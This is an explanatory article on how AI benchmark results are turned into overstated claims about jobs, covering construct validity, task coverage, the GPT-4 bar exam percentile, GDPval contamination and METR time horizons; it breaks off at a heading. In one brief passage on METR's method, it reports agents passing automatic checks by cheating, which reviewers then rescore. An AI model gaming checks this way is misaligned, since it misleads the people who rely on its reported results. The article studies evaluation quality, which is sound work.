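# Common distortions when AI benchmark results are turned into claims about jobs

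## From a test score to a claim about jobs

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores with most new models, and many recent benchmarks imitate office work such as closing a company's books or drafting a contract. Journalists, investors and officials often restate the scores as claims about employment, such as that AI now beats some profession or can do a given percentage of a country's work. Getting from the score to such a claim takes several steps of reasoning, which most people who repeat the claim leave out.

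One such claim appeared on October 1, 2026, under the headline "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants". It was based on a study by Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write test and training material for AI developers. In the study, described in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), twelve accountants each worked through four month-end closes simplified from an existing Mercor benchmark. They had to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the arithmetic and deliver a table. Their average score was about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

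The headline is broader than the study. "AI" means the leading models, since some cheaper ones scored below the accountants' average. "Accountants" means twelve people, and "junior" somewhat understates their experience, since all were licensed and had worked for an average of five and a half years. "Outperforms" is based on four tasks. Barton acknowledges most of this. Mercor's task writers had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models, with hidden requirements that compounded, so that one overlooked number could ruin a score. The participants had no colleagues to ask and no history with the company, which made the work harder for them. The test did not include client communication, so it could not measure any advantage people have there. Barton wrote that the results "do not mean accountants are replaceable", and that Mercor had considered not publishing them for fear of misinterpretation.

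The 37% is a human baseline, the measured performance or time of people on the same tasks. Without it, nobody could tell whether the model scored 100% because it was highly skilled or because the questions were easy. The test compares a model working alone with a person working alone, so it concerns automation, in which AI does a task in a worker's place. Mercor had meant to study augmentation, in which AI helps a worker do the task. Because the model scored perfectly on its own, Mercor could not use these tasks to measure how much its help would add.

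### What a score averages

To a benchmark's designers, a task is a single test item. A typical one comes from *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026), which has 480 questions about 116 occupations, based on the publications of regulators, licensing bodies and professional societies. It concerns the concentration of anaesthetic gas that a veterinarian should allow during surgery on a large animal. The right answer is at most 2 parts per million over one hour. The model picks from six options without access to the web. Each model answers every question three times, and its score is the share of correct answers.

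Other benchmarks are scored differently. Mercor's graders use a rubric, a list of criteria that a piece of work should meet. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) used a language model to judge whether each answer was better or worse than a fixed reference model's. A score of 75% could therefore mean that a model answered three quarters of the questions correctly, met three quarters of the criteria on a typical assignment without fully completing any assignment, or won three quarters of its comparisons with another model. Most readers will assume something like the first.

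An average across occupations also doesn't show how a model did in any one of them. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 60.3% on ORQA overall. It answered every question for financial managers correctly, 11% of those for flight attendants, and none of those for actuaries. The occupational scores are weak evidence on their own, because 480 questions across 116 occupations come to about four each, so the score of zero doesn't show that the model is useless to actuaries. Krishnan and colleagues limit their claim to knowledge that a reader can trace to a published source, which they distinguish from "overall occupational capability".

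### Tasks, occupations and jobs

An occupation is a category of work, such as paralegal, and a job is one position held by one worker. The paralegal occupation included 376,200 jobs in the United States in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. Most attempts to connect benchmarks with occupations use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database that describes occupations by their tasks and skills. Wan and colleagues count 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in it.

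The word "task" means something different in a job database than in a benchmark. "Meet with clients and other professionals to discuss details of case" is an O\*NET task for paralegals, and it covers hundreds of different meetings in a year. A benchmark item is a single instance, with the relevant files supplied and an answer that someone can mark, so a model that passes it has done one instance of one kind of work. The O\*NET list also has gaps. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) describes a Stanford working paper whose interviews with workers in six occupations found 79 tasks that the database lacked.

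### The seven premises

Getting from "the model passed most of the items" to "employers will need fewer of these workers" takes seven premises.

1. The test measures the ability it is named after.
2. Its tasks represent the occupation's tasks.
3. Success under test conditions carries over to the workplace.
4. The output is reliable and cheap enough to use.
5. The system can do enough of the occupation's tasks.
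6. Employers adopt the system.
7. Employers then demand less labour.

A score is direct evidence about only the first premise, and even there someone must check the items for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A score also provides a success rate and sometimes a cost, which are part of what the fourth premise requires. Researchers can check whether the tasks are representative, and how much of the occupation they cover, by comparing the items with a description of the work, without running a model. Finding out whether performance carries over to the workplace requires trials in workplaces. Measuring adoption and labour demand requires surveys, payroll records and employment statistics, which arrive months or years after the score.

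Weaker claims require fewer premises. "This model can help paralegals with research" requires only the first four, applied to research, and implies nothing about headcount. A distortion occurs when someone has evidence for a weaker claim like this but publishes one that requires all seven.

### A paralegal example

The numbers in this example are invented except where a source is named. Suppose a model passes 160 of the 200 items in a test of paralegal work, and a newspaper reports that AI can do 80% of a paralegal's job. 80% of the jobs in the Bureau's count would be about 300,000. Suppose also that a paralegal's 40-hour week consists of 8 hours of legal research, 12 of drafting, 8 of organising and filing documents, 8 of dealing with clients and witnesses, and 4 of trial support.

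The first question is whether the test measures paralegal ability. Reviewers find 20 items that the model passes even without the case file. Those items measured something else, perhaps memory of similar questions, so the reviewers drop them. They also find that the answer key was wrong in 10 of the 40 failures. The corrected score is 150 out of 180, or 83%, slightly higher than the published one. Real benchmarks have similar faults. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that developers sometimes train models to a benchmark, much as schools teach to an exam.

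The next step is to account for the mix of tasks. Of the 180 remaining items, 120 concern research and 60 concern drafting, because research questions are easier to mark. The model passes 90% of the research items and 70% of the drafting items. But the paralegal spends more time drafting, and weighting the two rates by hours gives 78%. The choice of weights matters. The Voorhees Center's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* reproduces O\*NET ratings in which job holders reported preparing legal documents daily and investigating the facts and law of cases only "more than monthly". Yet they rated the two almost equally important, at 84 and 78 out of 100.

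The imbalance is much larger across benchmarks as a whole. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents onto O\*NET. The items cluster in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Legal work is 70% digital but supplies 0.3% of the items. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to convenience, since designers favour work that is easy to specify and check.

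Now a law firm tries the model on live cases, where files are incomplete and instructions assume that the reader knows the client. The model's success rate on research and drafting falls from 78% to 60%. It could have risen instead if the firm's templates and precedents had made the work easier than the test. Hong and colleagues give a real figure for work closer to the job. They set models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the standard they expect of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the rubric on average.

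A 60% success rate does not save 60% of the time, because nobody knows in advance which 60% is right. Suppose that checking a piece of work takes a quarter as long as doing it, that the checker catches every error, and that a paralegal redoes each failure from scratch. If *H* is the number of hours the work used to take, *p* the success rate and *c* the checking time as a share of the original time, the hours saved are

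*H* × (*p* − *c*) = 20 × (0.60 − 0.25) = 7.

The price of running the model may matter little compared with this. In Barton's study, Claude Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each criterion it met, while the accountants cost $10.35.

Seven hours is 17.5% of the week. The test did not cover the other 20 hours, but AI may still be able to do some of that work. If the model also saves 3 of the 8 hours of organising and filing, the total rises to 10 hours, or 25%, and the benchmark would have missed those 3 hours. Such gaps are normal. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks with O\*NET and found at least five items for only 924 of 18,797 tasks. The benchmarks covered lawyers' tasks well but barely covered those of legal secretaries and court clerks, so a score on "legal work" may mainly reflect lawyers' work. Mercor calls the counts provisional because it chose the 29 benchmarks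 itself and left out those that leading models have already mastered.

Adding up hours like this also assumes that the tasks don't affect one another. A paralegal may draft a better affidavit after meeting the client, and handing the draft to a model could make the meeting less useful or the checking slower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that all five data sources behind its ratings of exposure (how much of an occupation's work AI could affect) make the same assumption.

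If firms employing half of all paralegals adopt the system, the average saving across the occupation is 5 hours a week, or 12.5%. Adoption can lag far behind capability. Wan and colleagues found low use of Claude for 79% of the tasks on which they predicted substantial time savings, though workers may have been using other companies' models. They named privacy and proprietary software among the main obstacles. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* notes that employers and workers can take time to adopt a new technology, but that AI might speed up the historical pace.

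The same 80% test score is compatible with several employment outcomes, because the effect on jobs depends on what firms do with the saved time. If the amount of paralegal work stays fixed, a 12.5% saving means about 47,000 fewer jobs. If lower prices bring in 15% more work, paralegal hours rise by 0.6%. And if lawyers begin to ask the model their research questions directly, the job loss could exceed 12.5%.

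Employment figures do not settle the matter yet. The Bureau projects almost no change in paralegal jobs between 2024 and 2034, but notes that AI may reduce demand. Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October* reported growth in late 2026 across the legal industry, which includes many occupations besides paralegals. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed fell 0.2% over the year to May 2025, while overall employment rose 0.8%. Neither report isolates the effect of AI.

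### Starting from a low score

Low benchmark scores can also lead to unsupported claims about jobs. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reported on a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, in which agents completed about one task in four. The article's summary concluded from this result that the promise of agents taking over jobs "didn't hold up". But an agent's failure to finish a whole task unaided is evidence about automation, and only weak evidence about augmentation.

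The paralegal formula assumes that the firm throws away every failed draft. On that assumption, a success rate of 25% and checking time of 25% give a saving of zero, which seems to support the sceptical headline. If a paralegal can instead repair half of the failed drafts in half the time it would take to redo them, the firm saves 3.75 of the 20 hours, even though the model fails three assignments in four.

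Low scores also go out of date. On Mercor's four accounting tasks, the best models of early 2025 scored below the accountants' average of 37%. OpenAI's o3 passed that mark in the spring of 2025, GPT-5 reached about 69%, and by October 2026 several models were at or near 100%. A claim in early 2025 that AI could not match an accountant on such work would have been accurate, but it would have been a poor basis for career plans because it stopped being true within a few months.

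## Construct validity: does a test measure the work it is named after?

A benchmark's designers may call it a test of reasoning, accounting or legal work, but the name is a hypothesis about what high-scoring models can do. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists first developed the idea for qualities such as personality, which, like skill at paralegal work, nobody can observe directly and compare with the test result.

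Three parts of construct validity matter for claims about jobs. Content validity depends on which items the test includes. A paralegal test with only research questions lacks content validity, because paralegals also draft documents and deal with witnesses. Criterion validity, also called predictive validity, depends on how well scores track an outcome outside the test. The paralegal test would have criterion validity if law firms found that models with higher scores produced more usable drafts. Structural validity depends on how the items relate to one another. If success on half of the items depends mainly on whether a model can read scanned pages, the total score mixes two abilities and measures neither well.

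A test can predict how well people will do a job without measuring the work itself. A spelling test might predict which trainee paralegals will do well, because careful people tend to spell well, even though spelling is a tiny part of the job. An employer could reasonably use it to choose between trainees, but spelling 80% of the words correctly would not mean that a trainee could do 80% of the job.

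### How often designers check

Bean and colleagues reviewed how often the designers of language-model benchmarks examine construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then read the remaining papers and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

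Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid. About a third compared the models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only constructed ones, such as questions about an invented conversation. In 12.3% of cases the designers took all their items from data that happened to be available, and in another 27% they took some. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested.

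The figures are somewhat uncertain. A second expert repeated the review for 46 papers, and the agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, which include many of the recent tests of office work. The percentages mostly describe what designers did and reported, so a test may be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues claimed more than their data establish when they wrote, on a web page about the review, that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters".

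They also examined in detail the GSM8K benchmark, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. They judged it a generally valid test of grade-school maths but were more doubtful about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A headline about accountants similarly gave Barton's study of month-end closes a broader label without any change in what the study tested.

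### Do tests with different names measure different things?

If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those from a test of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. After dropping eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they found that reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as with one another. Of the four abilities in the study, only summarisation had tests that agreed more with one another than with tests of other abilities.

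One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ followed rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they followed rankings on other tests of bias.

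Test format mattered too. Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a key, and free answers graded by a language model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Tests of work use very different formats, so if ORQA's multiple-choice questions and a test with a rubric rank models differently on accounting, the reason may be the format rather than the models' accounting ability. The study covered only tests in which the model answers a single prompt, so its coefficients may not hold for agents that work through a folder of files.

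These correlations also have a less damaging explanation. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so even tests of two separate abilities would rank them similarly. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated for a similar reason, since both grow with age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this general improvement from the abilities they were comparing.

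*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tried to check construct validity for tests of paid work. It used 421 configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, and twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, which tests every model under the same conditions. Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning that their designers intended them to stand in for professional work or the multi-step use of tools. One of these was *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), a set of office assignments for 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

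Zhu used factor analysis, a method that treats each score as a mixture of a few hidden abilities:

*x*ᵢⱼ = λⱼ₁*f*ᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂*f*ᵢ₂ + … + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, each *f* is one of the model's hidden abilities, or factors, each λ is the weight of that ability in the benchmark, and *e* is the part of the score the abilities don't explain. If professional work required a distinct ability, one factor would have a large weight in the four economic benchmarks and very little in the other eight.

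No such factor appeared under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. The strongest common pattern accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and the next strongest was weaker than the patterns that turn up by chance in random data of the same size. The strongest pattern also followed release date fairly closely (*R*² = 0.505), so a model's position on it depends a good deal on how new the model is.

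A structural test like this can miss small differences, so Zhu added a predictive one. It hides one economic benchmark and estimates each model's score on it from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its confidence interval excluded zero, which suggests the scores contain some information beyond a single general ability.

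The structural test found one ability, while the predictive test found signs of more than one. Zhu's explanation is that the tests set different thresholds. The structural test counts a pattern as a separate factor only if it stands out from noise, which is hard with 96 rows of data. A weak but real pattern can fail that test and still improve predictions, because it only has to reduce the average error slightly.

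Even the predictive result offers little support for a special ability to do paid work. The gain was at least as large on the eight academic and technical benchmarks as on the four economic ones. It also reversed when Zhu used decision-tree methods, although these methods predicted the economic scores less accurately overall.

When a developer announces that a new model is better at professional work, the benchmark behind the announcement may mostly reflect that the model is better at tests in general. That could still be good news for an employer if the work requires general ability. But leaderboard data cannot show whether it does, because both of Zhu's tests compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks, a limit Zhu accepts. Establishing criterion validity for a job requires comparing the scores with results from that job.

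### The bar exam

The best-known use of an exam result to draw conclusions about a profession involved lawyers. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that the model had placed "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam (Tech Brew, 2024). Most US law graduates must pass the bar exam before they can practise. The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito had put GPT-4's score at 297, above Arizona's high pass mark of 273, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

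Passing the bar exam and scoring in the top tenth are separate claims, because a pass mark is a fixed number of points and a percentile depends on who else is in the comparison. Bar examiners do not release results as percentiles, so somebody had to estimate one, and it is unclear who. ABA Journal attributed the figure to Katz and Bommarito, but Fast Company Middle East reported that the researchers had given no percentile and that OpenAI may have calculated it.

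Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, argued that the estimate placing GPT-4 at the 90th percentile was too high. He was suspicious partly because OpenAI had reported a jump of 80 percentile points over the previous model, GPT-3.5, and no other exam showed a gain close to that. The 90th percentile matched results from a February sitting in Illinois, and many people who take the exam in February failed it in July. Compared with a recent July group, GPT-4 ranked at the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays, Tech Brew reported. Among first-time test-takers, it ranked at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays, according to the abstract quoted by Boing Boing (2024). VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected the re-estimate.

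Martínez also said that a comparison of GPT-4 with actual lawyers should include only people who passed the exam, according to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. This must lower GPT-4's percentile again, because GPT-4 passed and so had outscored everyone who is left out. If 25 of every 100 first-time takers fail, then the 62 people GPT-4 beat include those 25 and 37 of the 75 who passed, which puts it at about the 49th percentile of those who passed.

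None of these corrections shows whether the score is evidence of ability in legal practice. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) describes a New York State Bar Association course on that question. The difficulty is that examiners designed the exam for people. It covers a narrow part of a lawyer's work, mainly recalling legal rules and applying them to written facts under time pressure. The exam can be this narrow because nearly everyone who sits it has been through law school and has other abilities that it doesn't test. They can remember what a client told them last week, notice that an instruction makes no sense, and telephone the court to ask. It is therefore reasonable to select people on their knowledge of the law, because those who have it usually have the other abilities too.

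A language model that passes a bar exam may lack the other skills a lawyer needs. It can learn legal rules from an enormous amount of text, including old exam questions and sample answers, without ever having kept track of a case for six months. It may also be far better than any lawyer at some tasks the exam doesn't test, such as reading a thousand pages in a few minutes. The link between passing the exam and being able to practise was established for human candidates, and researchers would have to establish it again for models.

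Exams can also rest on smaller assumptions about people. Bean and colleagues mention the AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's success on it is therefore little evidence of how well the model handles large numbers, although a person who can solve AIME problems could use a calculator for those.

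Newer legal benchmarks are closer to lawyers' actual work. Harvey LAB, which Mercor runs with the legal AI company Harvey, has 1,749 tasks built by attorneys and requires models to produce finished documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. The leading model on Mercor's 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27.4%. Someone who knew only about the exam would probably have guessed a much higher score. The low score does not mean that models became worse at legal work after 2023, because writing a usable memo is a different task from passing an exam, and a strict marking scheme can keep scores low even when most of a memo is right.

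### Which work the tests cover

Content validity is easier to check than the other parts of construct validity, because it requires only a list of the work and a list of the test items. For its map of the US economy, published in October 2026, Mercor used a language model to match test items to O\*NET tasks. Mercor counted a task as covered if five or more items matched it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks was covered. By this standard, the 29 benchmarks covered 208 of 923 occupations.

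Even that count of occupations is generous, because the 924 covered tasks average between four and five per covered occupation, while O\*NET lists about 20 for a typical occupation. Coverage also varies widely by field. Mercor found covered tasks in 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of 62 education occupations. Six of the 22 job families had no covered occupations.

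Mercor also estimated that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This figure is less reliable than the counts because it depends on a language model's estimates of how workers divide their time, and because several of Mercor's choices lower coverage. The company left out tests in which a model only answers questions, so a medical knowledge exam would not count as coverage of a doctor's tasks. It also limited the number of benchmarks in each job family, which lowers the figures for software most.

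Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. It began as a recruiting marketplace, according to Contrary Research, and says it now pays its experts $4 million a day. Identifying the work that existing benchmarks miss also identifies what the company could sell next. This is a reason to look for a second source, although it doesn't make the counts wrong, and Mercor published its list of benchmarks and its method.

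Wang and colleagues, who are academics, found a tilt towards computing across 43 benchmarks, similar to the one Mercor found. The agreement is less independent than it looks, because Mercor borrowed their method of matching items to tasks with a language model. Wang and colleagues did check their matches by hand on 90 items, with agreement of about 90%. When they sorted the items by skill, getting information and working with computers dominated, although they estimate that these two skills account for less than 5% of employment. Dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs, was largely missing.

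Retelling can also distort results about coverage. Wang and colleagues wrote on their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, that benchmarks focus on programming while 92.4% of employment lies elsewhere. The Decoder wrongly claimed from this that agent benchmarks were ignoring 92% of the US labour market. The study matched 3,186 items to office and administrative support alone, compared with 8,622 for computing and mathematics. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, the article that gives those counts, also reports that the benchmarks together covered 56.5% of all work activities. Every such percentage in the study is a multiple of 1/23, and Wang and colleagues divided work into 23 job families, so the figure seems to mean only that 13 families had at least one matching item, which is much easier to achieve.

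As in the paralegal example, AI may also be able to do work that no benchmark covers. Mercor's estimate that 90% of work lacks tests therefore doesn't support the claim that AI can do at most a tenth of American work.

### Why gradable tasks dominate

A benchmark designer may need to mark thousands of answers for every new model, which is inexpensive if a computer can do it. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a set of accounts balances. But it may take a year to find out whether a manager handled a resignation well, and even then two colleagues could disagree. A designer can also copy the files for a digital task so that every model starts from the same point, which isn't possible with a physiotherapy session.

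Professionals charge a lot to write realistic tasks, so benchmark designers tend to spend their budgets where the market is large. Mercor found that a task was more likely to be covered if its occupation had a large wage bill, meaning the total pay of everyone in it. Krishnan and colleagues distributed ORQA's questions among occupational groups according to the wage bill. They also relied on published sources, which favours work that regulators and professional bodies have written a lot about.

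Benchmark designers seem to choose tasks more for ease of marking than for how well the work pays. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, and managers are among the most valuable workers in the economy, yet management accounts for 1.4% of benchmark items. Much of management consists of decisions with unclear goals and slow results, for which a designer cannot write an answer key.

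Tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train on. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass. Models therefore get the most practice at the kinds of work that benchmarks already over-sample, and their scores can rise faster than their ability at the rest of the job, even if nobody cheats. Bean and colleagues similarly argue that researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on popular benchmarks, so the field's methods gradually become fitted to those tests. Models' scores dropped significantly on new questions similar to those in GSM8K.

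One way to look for this effect is to write items that developers have never seen. Mercor did this for GDPval, whose original items are public. Mercor's leaderboard shows how the top five models did on the original and new items.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
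| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five models scored lower on the extended version, by 13 to 27 points. Part of the drop could mean that Mercor's items are harder. But that alone would not obviously explain why Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped twice as much as Fable 5, which had the lowest score of the five on the public test and the highest on the new items. Some models may be more closely fitted to the public test than others. The two versions might also contain a different mix of work. Mercor sells unpublished tests, so it benefits if public ones look unreliable.

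### What a difference between two scores means

How much better one model looks than another depends on which items the test includes, and that choice is largely up to the designer. Suppose model A passes 40 of the 100 items in a paralegal test and model B passes 80, including all 40 that A passed. B looks twice as good. If the designer adds 100 easy items that the same two models both pass, A's score rises to 70% and B's to 90%, so B looks only 1.3 times as good. If the designer instead removes from the original test the 40 items that both models passed, A scores zero and B looks infinitely better.

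B is ahead in all three versions. The scale is ordinal, which means it puts things in order, but the distances and ratios between them have no fixed meaning. A score is a ratio scale for the number of items passed, since 80 is twice 40. But when someone treats it as a scale for ability at the job, "twice as good" has no clear meaning, and neither does the claim that progress has slowed because this year's gain was 5 points and last year's was 20.

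The practical value of an extra percentage point on a benchmark can also depend on the starting score. If a task has ten steps that must all go right, and errors at different steps are independent, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. A rise from 40% to 45% is just as large on the benchmark, but the model still fails the task almost every time. For other work, such as suggesting product names, a model that is right 40% of the time may already be useful, and further gains add little.

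Some leaderboards use Elo ratings, which come from chess. A lead of 100 Elo points means that graders should prefer the higher-rated model's work in about 64% of comparisons. Elo differences therefore measure how often a model wins, but a model can win nearly every comparison by being only slightly better each time. Time horizons, which express ability as the length of task a model can complete, are another attempt at a scale whose differences have a definite meaning.

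Zhu gives an example in which models keep their order although the measured distances between them change. Removing the benchmarks with signs of contamination from a price index based on benchmark scores left the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998, where 1 means identical rankings. It also moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. The removal would hardly affect a comparison of models, but it would change an estimate of the speed of progress.

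The order is not always certain either. In a 97-task banking benchmark on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard, the top five models scored between 55.7% and 59.8%, each with a margin of error of 8 to 9 points. A reader cannot tell from these scores alone which of the five is best. All five attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might separate them better than the margins suggest.

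Different tests rank models much more similarly when the range of models is wider, and this is the main argument for using imperfect tests. ORQA is a multiple-choice quiz, while GDPval consists of assignments that might take professionals hours, yet Krishnan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two among models tested on both. In Zhu's data, the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79. If a cheap quiz ranks models in nearly the same order as an expensive simulation of office work, a company with no time to run its own trials can get a decent first guess from the quiz. Tests built around occupations may improve that guess slightly. Zhu notes that Wan and colleagues compared ten models and found that their occupational benchmarks usually matched or beat general ones at predicting GDPval scores.

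However, much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, and almost any test will place a 2026 model above one from 2023. Rankings are less useful to a company choosing between models released in the same season, as the reshuffled order in Mercor's GDPval comparison suggests. For that purpose, Zhu recommends comparing models within a single release period. A claim about jobs depends on how much of the work a model can do to an acceptable standard, which no ranking measures. The best model on a leaderboard could be capable of nearly all of a paralegal's work or hardly any of it.

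## Time horizons and what they do not say about a working day

A percentage score on a test of office work is hard to relate to an actual day in an office. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure in units of time instead (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. By November 2026 the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

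METR says a time horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do a day's work, for reasons that come from how it measures horizons. Many people conclude otherwise because eight hours sounds like a working day. Most people know what an hour of work is like, which makes a horizon easier to grasp than a rubric score but also easier to misunderstand.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR draws its time-horizon tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and from a set of shorter tasks it wrote itself. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is right.

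METR then measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. According to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

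Next, METR connects the AI model to a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. This agent attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed the automatic check by cheating and rescore them where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log₂ *h*₅₀ − log₂ *t*)))

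Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*₅₀, the exponent is zero and *P* is one half. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, *h*₈₀, the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. Anyone who knows both horizons can work out the slope. Setting *P* to 0.8 and *t* to *h*₈₀ makes the exponential equal to one quarter, so

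*b* = ln 4 / log₂(*h*₅₀ / *h*₈₀).

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR figures reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures give a slope of about 0.56, from which the formula predicts a 26% success rate on an eight-hour task. The formula treats the eight hours as a single piece of work that either succeeds or fails, so this doesn't mean that GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of the work.

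GPT-5 is now far behind the best models. The next table shows what the formula predicts for longer horizons, assuming the slope stays the same. A newer model's curve could be steeper or flatter.

| 50% horizon | 30-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | 78% | 66% | 26% | 9% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes (twice GPT-5's) | 86% | 78% | 39% | 15% |
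| 27 hours (the best public models in November 2026) | 96% | 94% | 73% | 42% |

Even with a horizon of 27 hours, a model on this curve would fail more than a quarter of eight-hour tasks. It would also complete two fifths of the tasks that take a person a full week, so the horizon is not a limit on the length of task it can complete.

### Hours of whose time?

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person. An agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can run unattended for 27 hours. An agent might run for days on a long series of easy jobs, or complete one of the hardest tasks on METR's scale in an afternoon.

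METR doesn't count a long series of short tasks as one long task. For example, it treats a set of 1,000 mathematics problems that take an hour each as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the problems out. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the next step depends on what has already failed.

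Most working days are a mixture of shorter tasks. Suppose a paralegal's day consists of eight unrelated one-hour tasks, and that GPT-5 does as well on them as on METR's one-hour tasks, where it succeeds 66% of the time. It would complete about five of the eight, even though someone who looked only at its 2-hour-17-minute horizon might think it useless for an eight-hour day. On a single eight-hour task, its chance of success is only 26%. But if the paralegal's tasks were independent and the firm needed all eight to be right, the chance of that would be under 4%.

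### Half of what?

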